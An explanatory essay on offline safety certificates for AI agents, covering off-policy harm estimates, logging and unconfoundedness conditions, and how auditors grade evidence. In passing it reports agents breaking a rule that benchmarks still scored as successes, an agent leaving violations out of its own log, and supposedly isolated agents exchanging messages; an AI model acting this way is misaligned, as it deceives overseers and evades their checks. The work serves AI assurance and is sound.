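# Reporting verified, partially tested and assumed conditions in an offline agent certificate

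## What an offline agent certificate claims and what it depends on

An offline agent certificate is a signed statement that an AI agent's rate of harmful behaviour is at most a given limit, with a given confidence. It is "offline" because an auditor computes the figure without running the agent, using logs from a different system that has already handled the same kind of task. The auditor can therefore sign the certificate before the agent handles a real case. The technique, called off-policy evaluation, is older than AI agents. Engineers have long used it to choose advertisements and news articles, and medical statisticians use it to compare treatments.

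An offline agent certificate is based on a collection of logged trajectories. Each trajectory records what the system saw and did at each step of one run, together with the outcome. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) includes one from WebShop, a simulated online shop. In sixteen steps, a language model looks for a makeup palette, types a template placeholder into the search box by mistake, opens two products and presses the buy button, and the shop returns a score of 1. Many trajectories are much shorter. A system that decides once per case produces single-step records, each with one context, one action and one outcome.

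Running a new agent live costs money and can have irreversible side effects, as Liu and colleagues note, so people judge it indirectly from another system's runs. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, notes that a trial of a new medical treatment may be slow, expensive or unethical. The problem is worse when estimating a harm rate, since a live trial measures the harm by causing it. Old logs can also be reused. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, cite a figure of one billion candidate policies evaluated with the data needed for 21 ordinary live comparisons, provided that the logging system tried all the relevant actions often enough.

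### Reweighting the log

In this literature, a policy is any rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each context. The logging policy is the system that chose the actions in the log, including any human who steered it. The target policy is the agent the certificate is about. Where the two would choose different actions, the log records only the outcome of the logging policy's action.

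Suppose a company has a log of 10,000 refund requests. Its old system approved 6,600 of them automatically and sent the other 3,400 to a human. Of the automatic refunds, 108 were harmful, meaning the money went to someone with no right to it. A new agent would approve every request automatically, and the company will accept it only if at most 3% of requests end in a harmful refund. Nobody knows how many of the 3,400 requests sent to a human would have ended in harmful refunds if they had been approved automatically.

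The usual remedy is to let the records that match the new agent's behaviour stand in for those that don't. This requires each record to also include the propensity, which is the probability that the logging policy would choose the recorded action in the recorded context. Agarwal and colleagues therefore log the context, action, outcome and propensity for every decision. A record's importance weight is the target policy's probability of choosing the logged action divided by the propensity. The weight is above 1 if the target policy is more likely than the logging policy to choose that action, and 0 if the target policy would never choose it.

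Write $x_i$ for the recorded context of case $i$, $a_i$ for the action, $p_i$ for the propensity, and $y_i$ for the outcome, which is 1 if harm followed and 0 if not. Let $\pi(a \mid x)$ be the target policy's probability of action $a$ in context $x$. The inverse-propensity estimate of the target policy's harm rate is then the weighted average

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}\, y_i .$$

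In the refund case, the operator supplies a propensity of 0.66 for automatic approval on every request. The new agent always approves automatically, so each automatic approval has a weight of 1/0.66, about 1.52, and each referral has a weight of 0. The 108 harmful refunds count as 108/0.66 = 163.6 over 10,000 requests, for an estimated harm rate of 1.64%.

The weighting excludes the 3,400 referrals entirely. The resulting estimate still includes about 56 harmful refunds by the new agent on requests that were not approved automatically, a figure extrapolated from the other 6,600 requests.

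### The three conditions

Three conditions license that extrapolation. To state them, let $X$, $A$ and $\mu(a \mid x)$ be the context, the action and the logging policy's action probability as they really were, whatever the log contains. Let $Y(a)$ be the outcome that action $a$ would bring about in the case at hand. Each case has one such outcome per possible action, and only one of them ever happens. The quantity the certificate is about is

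$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid X)\, Y(a)\Big],$$

the average harm if the target policy had handled the same stream of cases.

Overlap is the requirement that

$$\pi(a \mid x) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu(a \mid x) > 0 \quad \text{for every context } x \text{ that can occur.}$$

In words, the logging policy must have had a positive chance of choosing every action the target policy may take in the same context. Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, observes that violations are common in real systems because logging policies often contain hard eligibility rules or safety constraints. This is awkward for a safety certificate because the more strictly the logging policy avoided an action, the less we can learn from its log about an agent that would take it.

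Logging correctness is the requirement that every case in the stated period has a record, and that each record satisfies

$$(x_i, a_i, y_i, p_i) = \big(X_i,\; A_i,\; Y_i(A_i),\; \mu(A_i \mid X_i)\big).$$

This condition means that the log is complete and that its contexts, actions, outcomes and propensities are what actually occurred. Theoretical papers seldom list it. Tamano, for instance, assumes consistency (the observed outcome is the one that belongs to the action taken) but otherwise takes the data as given. Agarwal and colleagues complain that the theory takes correct data for granted, although they are hard to ensure in practice. At the news site MSN, editors sometimes overrode the system's choice by locking an article in place, and a typical log would have contained only the editors' override.

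The problem takes other forms with language-model agents. Liu and colleagues describe a run in which the model output a command to go to a garbage can, which was impossible at that point, and the surrounding software replaced it with a command to go to a cabinet. The action field correctly recorded the trip to the cabinet. But calculating that action's propensity from the model's probability of writing the cabinet command would have given the wrong number.

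An agent's log can be accurate but incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes two possible worlds, one in which the agent never broke the rule and one in which it did but left the event out of its log. The log is identical in both. Sealing it against later tampering does not solve this problem, because the event was never recorded. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) states the same result as a distinction between a log's integrity and its completeness.

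Unconfoundedness is the requirement that

$$\{Y(a)\}_a \;\perp\; A \;\mid\; X .$$

One condition is that, given the recorded context, the logging policy chose its action independently of anything else that affects the outcome. In a hospital, Taufiq explains, this means that the data contain all the information clinicians used to choose treatments. This is a strong condition, because a doctor who bases treatment on an unrecorded impression of the patient violates it if that impression helps predict the outcome.

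### Where the argument uses each condition

Under these conditions the inverse-propensity estimate is unbiased: over many logs of the same kind it neither overstates nor understates $V(\pi)$ on average. The proof is short, and it makes each condition's job visible. Start with the expected contribution of one record, $\mathbb{E}[\,y_i\,\pi(a_i \mid x_i)/p_i\,]$. Logging correctness permits the first move, from what the log contains to what happened:

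$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(A \mid X)}{\mu(A \mid X)}\, Y(A)\right].$$

Next, average over the action that the logging policy chose. Each action $a$ comes up with probability $\mu(a \mid X)$, and this cancels the $\mu(a \mid X)$ in the denominator:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a:\,\mu(a \mid X) > 0} \pi(a \mid X)\; \mathbb{E}\big[Y(a) \mid X, A = a\big]\Big].$$

The cancellation again relies on logging correctness, because the recorded propensity must be the real one. The inner expectation is now the harm rate of action $a$ among cases with context $X$ where the logging policy chose $a$, but the certificate requires the rate among all cases with that context. Unconfoundedness makes the two rates equal, so $\mathbb{E}[Y(a) \mid X, A = a]$ becomes $\mathbb{E}[Y(a) \mid X]$.

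The sum includes only actions that the logging policy sometimes took, while $V(\pi)$ includes every action the target policy might take. Overlap guarantees that the first set contains the second, so the sum equals $V(\pi)$ exactly. If overlap fails, the sum omits any harm from the missing actions. Because harm is never negative, a failure of overlap can only make the agent look safer than it is, provided the other two conditions hold.

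There is good evidence that the argument works when somebody has arranged for its conditions to hold. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes a test on the search engine Bing. For five weeks, engineers applied a random multiplier to the threshold that decides which advertisements appear prominently, and logged 22 million result pages. They used these pages to estimate how a threshold about 18% lower would have affected clicks, revenue and the number of advertisements. The estimates closely matched measurements from a second batch of traffic that ran with the lower threshold. But the engineers drew and recorded the multipliers themselves, so they knew the propensities and knew that nothing else had influenced the choice. The auditor of an agent usually has only the log that the old system left. Such an auditor can verify some of the conditions, only partially test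 others, and only assume the rest.

### Runs of several steps

An agent that acts many times in a run needs the product form of the estimate. Let $h_{i,t}$ be everything recorded in run $i$ before its action at step $t$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the run caused harm. The probability of a whole run is a product of two kinds of factor, the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses. The responses depend on the action and not on who took it, so they cancel when one divides the run's probability under the target policy by its probability under the logging policy. What is left is one ratio per step:

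$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}{p_{i,t}} .$$

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019) prove the corresponding identity for sequential decisions in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*. The identity requires the single-decision conditions to hold at every step, given the whole recorded history. The paper calls the stepwise version of unconfoundedness sequential ignorability.

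The formula is correct but close to unusable for long runs. Suppose the logging policy takes the target's action with probability 0.66 at each of sixteen steps. It then matches the target at every step in about 13 runs out of 10,000, and each of those 13 has a weight of about 771. One more or one fewer harmful run among them changes the estimate by nearly eight percentage points. The problem is worse with real language models. Liu and colleagues measured the products on four agent benchmarks and found that they spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The exact spread should be treated with some caution, because their propensities were proxies obtained by re-scoring the recorded text with the model. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that the reliability of this technique depends on details of the model provider's interface.

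Liu and colleagues' own solution is to drop the weights and train a simulator of the environment on the logs. The simulator ranked agents well, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 against real runs, but its scores could be far off. On one question-answering benchmark, it gave an agent a score of 0.51, while real runs gave 0.17. An error of that size may not matter to a developer choosing between two agents, but it would invalidate a certificate, which compares an agent's score with a limit.

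The other option is to claim less. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates a coaching agent turn by turn from its deployment logs and explicitly does not claim an unbiased value estimate for whole conversations. The refund case is limited to one decision per request for the same reason.

### What the 95% covers

An estimate of 1.64% from 10,000 requests might have come out a little higher or lower with a different 10,000. The certificate therefore states an upper bound. The weighted outcome $w_i y_i$ is 1/0.66 for the 108 harmful automatic refunds and 0 for everything else, so its variance is

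$$s^2 = 0.0108 \times \left(\frac{1}{0.66}\right)^2 - 0.01636^2 \approx 0.0245 ,$$

and the standard error of the average is $\sqrt{0.0245/10{,}000}$, or 0.157 percentage points. Under the normal approximation, which treats the average of many records as following a bell curve, the one-sided 95% upper bound lies 1.645 standard errors above the estimate:

$$1.64\% + 1.645 \times 0.157\% \approx 1.89\% .$$

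That is well below the 3% limit. The calculation treats the requests as independent draws, which would be wrong if a few customers had sent hundreds each. The bell curve is also a choice. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) instead uses an empirical Bernstein bound, which needs only a known ceiling on the weighted outcomes and holds at any sample size. That bound gives 2.19% on the refund figures, so the choice of method changes the result somewhat, but it stays below the limit.

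The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound. Under the standard definition, given in *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), a lower bound on a policy's value must be at or below the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the probability is over the draw of the logged runs. An upper bound on harm must be at or above the true rate with the same probability. If we collected many refund logs in the same way and computed a bound from each, about 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true rate. This does not mean that the new agent has a 95% chance of a harm rate below 1.89%. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of how people read such figures, finds that such misreadings are common even among very experienced, well-educated readers.

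More importantly for a certificate, the 95% covers only sampling error. Taufiq separates statistical uncertainty in off-policy evaluation, which comes from limited data and imperfect models, from uncertainty that would remain even with infinite data because the log does not determine the answer. As the proof above shows, the second kind arises when one of the three conditions is false. The weighted average then converges to a number other than $V(\pi)$, and the confidence bound converges to that same number. With a hundred times as many refund requests in the same proportions, the bound would fall from 1.89% to 1.66% whether or not the conditions hold.

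Suppose that in another log with the same spread of weighted outcomes, a false condition pulls the estimate half a percentage point below the true harm rate. With 1,000 records, the margin for sampling error is 0.81 points. This is larger than the half-point error, so the nominal 95% bound still lies above the true rate in about 74% of logs. With 10,000 records, that share falls to about 6%. With a million, it is practically zero, so more data of the same kind makes the certificate more precise but almost certain to be wrong.

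Different data can help with gaps in overlap. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* computes two intervals, one for the limited sample and one for the regions that the logging policy hardly explored. Collecting more data narrows the first, but the practical way to narrow the second is to change how the logging system chooses its actions. An auditor with a finished log cannot do that. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same distinction for offline learning, where coverage comes from the old policy and poor coverage can make a guarantee uninformative however simple the problem is.

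The 95% also doesn't account for change over time. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the estimate predicts the future only as long as the stream of cases that produced the log stays the same. In their deployment at MSN, breaking news suddenly shifted readers' interests. A refund log from the spring is evidence about spring requests, so a certificate should give the log's dates next to the bound.

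## Deciding which level each condition gets

An auditor gives each condition of a certificate one of three levels. A condition is verified if the auditor established it, within a stated scope, from evidence that would have been different had the condition been false. It is partially tested if it passed a test the auditor ran that could detect some violations but not others. It is assumed if the auditor has no evidence about whether it holds.

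The levels describe the evidence, not how sure the auditor feels. An auditor may be nearly certain that a condition holds because the engineers who built the old system seemed careful and honest. But the reader of the certificate has never met those engineers, so the level is still "assumed".

To decide a condition's level, the auditor splits it into smaller claims and gives each a scope. For each claim, the auditor asks whether the available evidence would differ if the claim were false, and whether that evidence can confirm the claim or only refute it. If the evidence refutes the claim, the auditor does not sign.

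### Splitting a condition into sub-claims

Most conditions bundle several claims that need different evidence. Logging correctness contains at least five: every case has a record, and the recorded contexts, actions, outcomes and propensities are all correct. In the refund case, suppose the auditor can obtain the company's bank statements, which the refund system cannot edit. An automatic refund missing from the log would appear in the statements as a payment with no matching record, so the auditor can verify that the log contains every automatic refund in the months they cover. This check would not catch every missing referral, because a request that a human turned down leaves no payment. Nor would it confirm the propensity of 0.66, because the payments would match the log just as well if 52% of requests had a 90% chance of automatic approval and the rest had a 40% chance, which also averages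 66%. The propensities need separate tests, such as a check that the importance weights average 1.

*EnvOS* (2026), a pipeline for auditing agents that operate computers, divides its checks in a similar way. An archive of the screens delivered to an agent is evidence of what reached the agent, but not of whether the agent understood it. According to the paper, passing one part of the audit does not imply that anyone checked another part.

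Splitting a condition can also separate a checkable claim from an uncheckable one. In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) study what hospital records can reveal about patients' biology when clinicians decide which laboratory tests to order. They assume that every kind of patient had some chance of getting a test and some chance of not getting it, and they mark this assumption as partly checkable. Some of their results require only that some patients got the test and others did not, which anyone can check by counting. Another result requires that patients in every hidden physiological state at every hospital had some chance of each outcome, which can't be checked because the records do not contain those states.

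Splitting a condition also helps if part of it fails. *Robust Bayesian Method for Refutable Models* (2024) treats an assumption that data might contradict as a combination of weaker assumptions, one of which is responsible for the contradiction. An auditor who has split a condition in this way knows which part failed and can keep the evidence for the others.

The estimate depends on every sub-claim being true, so if the certificate gives a whole condition a single level, it should be the lowest level among the sub-claims. Otherwise a condition with one verified half and one assumed half could be reported as "partially tested", although nobody had tested the assumed half. Similarly, AssessLite's *Auditing the assumptions behind a causal estimate*, the guide to a software package for this kind of audit, caps the overall decision at "conditional" if anything is untested or unresolved.

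### Whether the evidence would differ

The reason for asking whether the evidence would differ is a short proposition by Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*. Let $z$ be a case as it really was, $q(z)$ the part of it that the auditor can observe, and $f(z)$ the truth or falsity of the claim. A checker is a function $h$ that gives a verdict from the observation alone. A checker with

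$$h(q(z)) = f(z) \quad \text{for every case } z$$

exists if and only if $f$ has the same value in all cases that share an observation. The proof takes two lines. If such a checker exists, equal observations get equal verdicts, so $f$ cannot differ between them. Conversely, if $f$ never differs between cases with the same observation, the checker can simply return the value they share. It follows that if two cases have the same record and opposite truth, no checker that uses only the record is right on both.

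Two such cases exist for the refund log. If the 3,400 referred requests were no worse than the others, the new agent's harm rate would be 1.64%. But the old system may have referred them because of a suspicious feature that it did not record. If 10% of them would have ended in harmful refunds if approved, the new agent would cause 108 + 340 harmful refunds in 10,000 requests, a rate of 4.48%, well above the 3% limit. The log would be identical in both cases, so neither a better statistical method nor a more diligent auditor with the same log could tell them apart.

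The auditor can apply the proposition by trying to describe a violation that would leave all the evidence unchanged. One such violation is enough to rule out "verified". Failing to think of one is less conclusive, because the proposition covers every case that fits the evidence, including those nobody has imagined. This is the least reliable part of the procedure, so it would be sensible to have a second person look for violations.

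A repeated check can't catch mistakes it shares with the original. Two separately written programs applied Huang's 20 rules for a customer-service agent to 456 recorded runs and agreed on all 9,120 verdicts. As Huang points out, this agreement is evidence only about the code, because both programs used the same interpretation of the rules and would have agreed even if that interpretation were wrong.

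### Untestable and untested

An auditor may lack evidence for a condition because the data could never contain any, or because nobody tested for it. The certificate should record which reason applies, so that readers know whether they can ask the operator to run the missing test.

*A general theory of identification* (2020) gives a precise definition. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of all possible states of the world, $\lambda(S)$ the data that state $S$ would produce, and $\mathcal{A}$ the states in which the assumption holds. The assumption is a priori irrefutable if

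$$\{\lambda(S) : S \in \mathcal{A}\} = \{\lambda(S) : S \in \mathcal{S}\}.$$

An assumption is irrefutable if every possible dataset could have come from a world where the assumption holds. Any other assumption is refutable, although a particular dataset may fail to refute it. The claim that an outcome lies between 0 and 1 is refutable because an observed value of 2 would contradict it. Unconfoundedness is irrefutable from the refund log alone because any possible log could have come from a world in which the referred requests were no worse than the approved ones.

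An auditor can make this judgement before opening the log, but it depends on which data are available. Shahin and colleagues show that ordinary hospital records are not enough to establish that the same physiology leads to the same outcomes at every hospital. The claim becomes testable if clinicians measure the right things for everyone. For example, if the physiology has only two states and the hospitals have different mixes of patients, two tests with independent errors are enough. A certificate should therefore call a condition "untestable from the log" rather than "untestable".

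A condition is untested if a usable test for it exists but has produced no result. Huang's records distinguish a method that is "configured but not run" from one that ran and found nothing. In both cases the auditor has no violations to report, but only a method that ran has produced evidence.

A sensitivity analysis cannot raise the level of a condition, because it only calculates how far the result would move under a supposed violation. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) notes that an analyst can always run one, whereas an empirical test for violations is not always feasible. The two are complementary, but AssessLite somewhat blurs the distinction. One of its tests of the assumption ledger calculates how strong unmeasured confounding would have to be to matter, and a reassuring answer counts towards the decision to proceed. The certificate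 should report that answer beside the bound, but not as evidence that confounding is absent.

### Confirming a claim and failing to refute it

Some evidence would reveal any violation of a claim, while other evidence would reveal only a few kinds. Complete bank statements would show any missing automatic refund, so a full match confirms that none is missing. A statistical test usually checks for one kind of departure, so passing it doesn't rule out the others. Taufiq makes this point about digital twins, simulations meant to predict how a real system would respond to an intervention. A failed test is sound evidence that the twin is wrong, but Taufiq warns that no number of passed tests lets us infer that it is right.

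The table puts the questions together.

| Violations that would change the evidence | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|
| All, within the stated scope | No violation found | Verified |
| Some | Test passed | Partially tested |
| Some or all | Nobody ran the test | Assumed (untested) |
| None | No test possible | Assumed (untestable from this evidence) |
| Some or all | Violation found | No level, and no certificate |

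A refuted condition stops the certificate because the proof that the estimate is unbiased uses all the conditions. Strong evidence for overlap does not compensate for propensities that are known to be wrong. AssessLite likewise gives the decision "abstain" if the estimate relies on a claim that has clearly failed.

A failed test does not always refute the condition it was aimed at, because the test may need assumptions of its own. Shahin and colleagues consider a test of whether biology works the same way everywhere, which compares average outcomes for patients at different hospitals whose records have the same computer-generated summary. In a worked example, the outcomes differ by 9.6 percentage points although the biology is identical, because the summary leaves out some relevant information and the hospitals treat different mixes of patients. They therefore recommend reporting the comparison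 as a test of a joint hypothesis, which includes the test's own assumptions. An auditor with a failed test of this kind should not sign until separate evidence shows that the fault lies in one of those assumptions and not in the condition itself.

### Huang's ledger for 456 telecom runs

Huang uses the proposition to build an assurance ledger, a table that gives a status to each requirement someone would like to claim an agent meets. A requirement is "established" if evidence of the required kind, for the right system and the right set of cases, shows that it is met. It is "addressed but not established" if a method in use could supply such evidence but the evidence falls short, and "unaddressed" if no method in use could supply it. Where the evidence falls short, the ledger includes the reason, such as a counterexample, too few relevant cases, absent evidence or an unresolved assumption.

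The statuses nearly match the three levels. "Addressed but not established" covers both requirements the agent broke and requirements with no evidence yet. A certificate has to separate these, because a violation blocks the certificate and a missing test does not.

Huang filled in the ledger for 456 published runs of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model acts as a customer-service agent. The runs cover four attempts at each of 114 telecom tasks. The benchmark's own scoring failed 231 runs. Adding a rule checker raised the number of flagged runs to 391, a check on whether what the agent had read supported its actions raised it to 401, and a monitor trained to warn of failures raised it to 407. Huang does not count the remaining 49 runs as compliant, because they could contain a failure that none of the methods looks for.

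Thirteen of the 20 rules had at least one violation. One of these forbids the agent from restoring a phone line after a record has shown that its contract has ended. The rule applied in 32 runs and the agent broke it in 30, yet the benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes. Huang also considers a gate that refuses such calls before they take effect. The rule then holds exactly, provided every relevant call goes through the gate. But the agent with the gate is a different system, so the ledger has separate entries that list the rule as established for the gated agent and not established for the original. A related requirement, never to restore a line whose contract has *actually* ended, stays unaddressed for both systems because no available source shows the true state of the contract.

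The other seven rules had no violations, and Huang marks them as established only for these 456 runs. One of them allows at most one tool call per message. It applied in every run. To turn the absence of violations into an upper bound on the violation rate $r$, note that $n$ independent cases contain no violation with probability $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

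$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Huang obtains about 2.6% by counting the 114 tasks as the independent units. Counting all 456 runs as independent would give 0.66%, which Huang calls optimistic because four attempts at the same task are likely to resemble one another. An auditor with a limit of 1% would fail the agent on the first count and pass it on the second, although both use the same results, which are all zeros. The 2.6% would apply to real customers only if the tasks were a fair sample of what customers ask for, which Huang does not claim.

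A count of zero violations also shows only that the agent followed the rule as worded. Another rule requires the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling a top-up. It applied in 181 runs, and the agent never violated it. In one of these runs, the agent read that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer there was plenty left, and then sold a top-up for two dollars. This did not violate the rule, because the rule requires only that the agent check the usage first.

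### What a passed test is worth

Violations of a rule are usually easier to count than violations of a statistical assumption. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) work on a certificate that depends on such an assumption, and they are unusually frank in reporting their test of it.

Baheri and Wei's certificate is for a filter that sits between an agent and its tools. The filter reduces the agent's whole transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, called predicates, such as whether the agent has permission to write files, and blocks certain tool calls depending on those facts. Baheri and Wei use logs to compute an upper bound on the probability that any agent behind the filter causes irreversible harm within a fixed number of steps. The bound depends on a Markov assumption, which is that given the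 current facts and the chosen tool call, the rest of the transcript carries no further information about what happens next. If the predicates leave out an important fact, the assumption fails and the bound may be too low.

To test the assumption, they took each combination of facts and tool call that had enough data, which they call a row, and compared what happened next after different previous states. If the assumption holds, the previous state should make no difference. The test rejected the assumption in none of the 160 rows in a small grid world and none of the 15 rows in a simulated file system. They then deleted a predicate that the file system needed, which recorded whether the agent had obtained confirmation for its task, and the test rejected the assumption in 4 of 7 rows.

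The deletion experiment shows that the test can reject. Without it, the 0 of 15 rejections could have come from a test that never rejects anything. But the test checks for dependence only one state back, and only in rows with enough visits. When Baheri and Wei also took the previous action into account, the grid had no testable rows left, and the rejections in the damaged file system fell from four to two. Testing for more kinds of dependence left less data for detecting each one. They conclude: "The test can refute a predicate set, never certify one." By the definitions above, the Markov assumption is partially tested.

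It is also possible to work out how much a missed violation would matter. Baheri and Wei measure departures from the assumption by a number $\eta$. For a given row, they take the probabilities of the possible next states under two different histories and add up the absolute differences. $\eta$ is a ceiling on this sum for all rows and histories. Changing one set of probabilities into the other means moving at most $\eta/2$ of probability from some outcomes to others. In the worst case, each step moves that much from safe outcomes to harmful ones, so over $T$ steps the bound on the risk rises by at most

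$$\frac{T\eta}{2}.$$

In the file system, a run has at most $T = 10$ steps and the risk budget is 0.05. A declared departure of $\eta = 0.01$ can therefore use up $10 \times 0.01 / 2 = 0.05$, the whole budget.

The data were too noisy to measure a departure that small. The largest difference observed in the file system was 0.08. To see how large a difference chance alone could produce, Baheri and Wei shuffled the previous-state labels, which removes any real dependence, and measured again. The 95th percentile of the shuffled results was about 0.20. The 0.08 is therefore well within the noise, but if it were real, it could add as much as 0.42 to the risk. A departure of 0.20 could add 1, and the certificate would then guarantee nothing.

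The noise figure describes the largest measured difference, while the rejections come from a separate likelihood-ratio test that may detect smaller departures in rows with many visits. Baheri and Wei say that their two examples do not establish the test's power, which is its probability of detecting a real violation. In the file system, reading a file obtains confirmation half the time. If this chance differed by half a percentage point between two histories, which corresponds to $\eta = 0.01$, a rough calculation shows that a test would need about 157,000 visits after each history to detect the difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level. The log used for the certificate has 4,000 episodes of at most ten calls, or at most 40,000 calls. For $\eta = 0.20$, about 390 visits after each history would be enough.

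Baheri and Wei warn that adding a predicate after a failed test and retesting makes the set of predicates depend on the data, which their guarantee does not cover. They recommend using separate logs for development and certification. The same advice applies to any condition an operator has repaired or narrowed after a failure.

### Reporting the detectable violation

A passed test should therefore be reported with its detectable violation, the smallest departure that the test would probably have caught with the available data. The auditor has to choose what "probably" means and report that choice. The auditor then works out how much harm a violation of that size could hide and adds an allowance for it to the bound. A passed test supports the certificate if the total is still below the limit, and is otherwise too weak to support it.

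In the refund log, for example, 6,492 of the 6,600 automatic refunds have the label "harmless". Suppose the auditor draws 300 of these 6,492 at random, investigates each one thoroughly and finds that all the labels are right. If 1% of the "harmless" labels were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no error with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The detectable violation is therefore an error rate of 1%, which the check would have detected about 95% of the time.

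An error rate of 1% would mean 65 harmful refunds were logged as harmless. Adding them to the 108 known ones raises the estimate from 1.64% to 2.62% and the upper bound from 1.89% to 2.95%, just under the 3% limit. With a sample of only 200 and again no errors, the detectable violation would be about 1.5%, or 97 harmful refunds. The estimate alone would then be 3.1%. The auditor could truthfully write "labels checked, no errors found" in both cases, but only the larger sample supports the certificate.

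The allowance also lowers the confidence level. The original bound can fail with probability 5%, and so can the label check. Huang combines bounds by adding their error probabilities, which doesn't require the errors to be independent. The 2.95% figure therefore holds with at least 90% confidence, rather than 95%.

Economists face the same problem when they estimate a policy's effect by comparing changes in two groups, which assumes that the groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. They usually check this assumption by looking for a difference in trends before the policy began. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of these methods, discusses the low power of such checks and describes "non-inferiority" tests as an improvement. These tests presume that the violation of parallel trends is large, and reject that presumption only if the data provide strong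 evidence that the violation is small. A small dataset therefore tends to fail a non-inferiority test, whereas it would tend to pass the usual check. For small vaccine trials, *Negative Control Outcome Adjustment in Early-Phase Randomized Trials* (2024) suggests a similar test that requires the analyst to state in advance how large an effect would be tolerable.

*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) also reports the smallest tolerance at which such a test would pass. This is similar to the detectable violation, but it depends on the observed data, while an auditor can calculate a detectable violation from the test's design before seeing the result. The two are equal for a random sample with no errors.

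These tests can verify a weaker claim. The random sample of 300 labels only partially tests the claim that every label is right, but if the auditor's own investigations are reliable, it verifies with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the "harmless" labels are wrong. The certificate can use this weaker claim if it includes the 1% allowance for wrong labels.

The method works only for the kind of violation that the test measures. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* cautions that passing a non-inferiority test gives no formal guarantee for the confidence interval of the final estimate, since trends may diverge later. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) describes a test that often misses a small violation that still biases the estimate. It advises justifying the assumption in advance instead of relying on the test. An auditor should likewise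 justify a partially tested condition in advance and report those reasons along with the test result.

### Why three levels

Conditions like Baheri and Wei's Markov assumption need a level between checked and unchecked, even though two levels would be simpler. If the certificate listed the assumption as checked, readers would take 0 of 15 rejections as proof. If it listed the assumption as unchecked, it would omit the fact that the test detected a missing predicate. Operators would then also have less reason to run the test, because a failure could invalidate the certificate but a pass could never improve it.

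*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026), which is about validating simulated outcomes, aims to separate what is testable from what is not, but its table of assumptions needs entries in between. One assumption is "partially testable per component", and another is testable at each step but not for the steps taken together. Shahin and colleagues also have a "partly" in their table. Both tables show what someone could test in principle, whereas a certificate has to show what someone did test, so it must also distinguish untested conditions from untestable ones.

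If evidence were graded from one to ten, two auditors would struggle to agree on whether 300 checked labels deserve a six or a seven, and a reader could not convert either number into a harm rate. The detectable violation distinguishes stronger tests from weaker ones in units that a reader can use. The drawback of using three levels is that "partially tested" covers both strong and weak tests, so it means little without the detectable violation beside it.

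AssessLite's verdicts suggest a refinement, because a test can return "not resolvable at this n" (the sample is too small to tell) as well as "stable" or "unstable". If the smallest violation a test could detect is larger than any that could realistically occur, the test had no real chance of failing, and the auditor should call the condition assumed even though the test found no violation.

### Conditions beyond the three

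Besides overlap, logging correctness and unconfoundedness, a 95% bound on future harm requires independent runs, valid harm labels and a stable environment. The certificate should give each of these conditions its own level.

**Independent runs.** The 95% is correct only if the auditor counts independent runs. If the 10,000 refund requests came from 2,500 customers, and each customer's four requests always had the same result, the log would contain only 2,500 independent cases. The standard error would double and the upper bound would rise from 1.89% to 2.15%. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) makes the related point that resending an identical request to a deterministic model is a replay and not a new observation.

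Agents can also affect one another's runs. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, replayed pairs of runs in which the first run scheduled a write to a shared service. The write changed the value scored in the second run in 150 of 200 pairs. It never did when each run had its own storage, or when the evaluators waited for the write to finish and then restored the service and checked it. Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays that produced these frequencies, so the experiment shows how the problem arises but not how common it is. Giving agents separate environments does not always isolate them in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents in one evaluation, all meant to be isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

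An auditor can verify that runs are independent with respect to a particular shared resource by confirming that no run could access what another had left there. If a connection remains, Casheekar and Tangirala recommend modelling it or counting the connected runs as one unit. In their replay, they grouped 400 runs into 200 pairs. The influence within each pair remained, but the analysis no longer counted its two runs as separate evidence.

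**Valid harm labels.** A label can accurately record someone's decision and still be wrong about harm, because that person decided too early or used the wrong definition. Casheekar and Tangirala scored the same set of delayed operations twice. They counted 50 successes out of 200 when the agent stopped, and 200 out of 200 after the operations finished. Similarly, a refund can look harmless for weeks until the account's rightful owner complains. The certificate should therefore state how long after each refund the company assigned the label. Cases that are still open should count as unresolved, or as harmful if the auditor wants to be cautious, but not as harmless.

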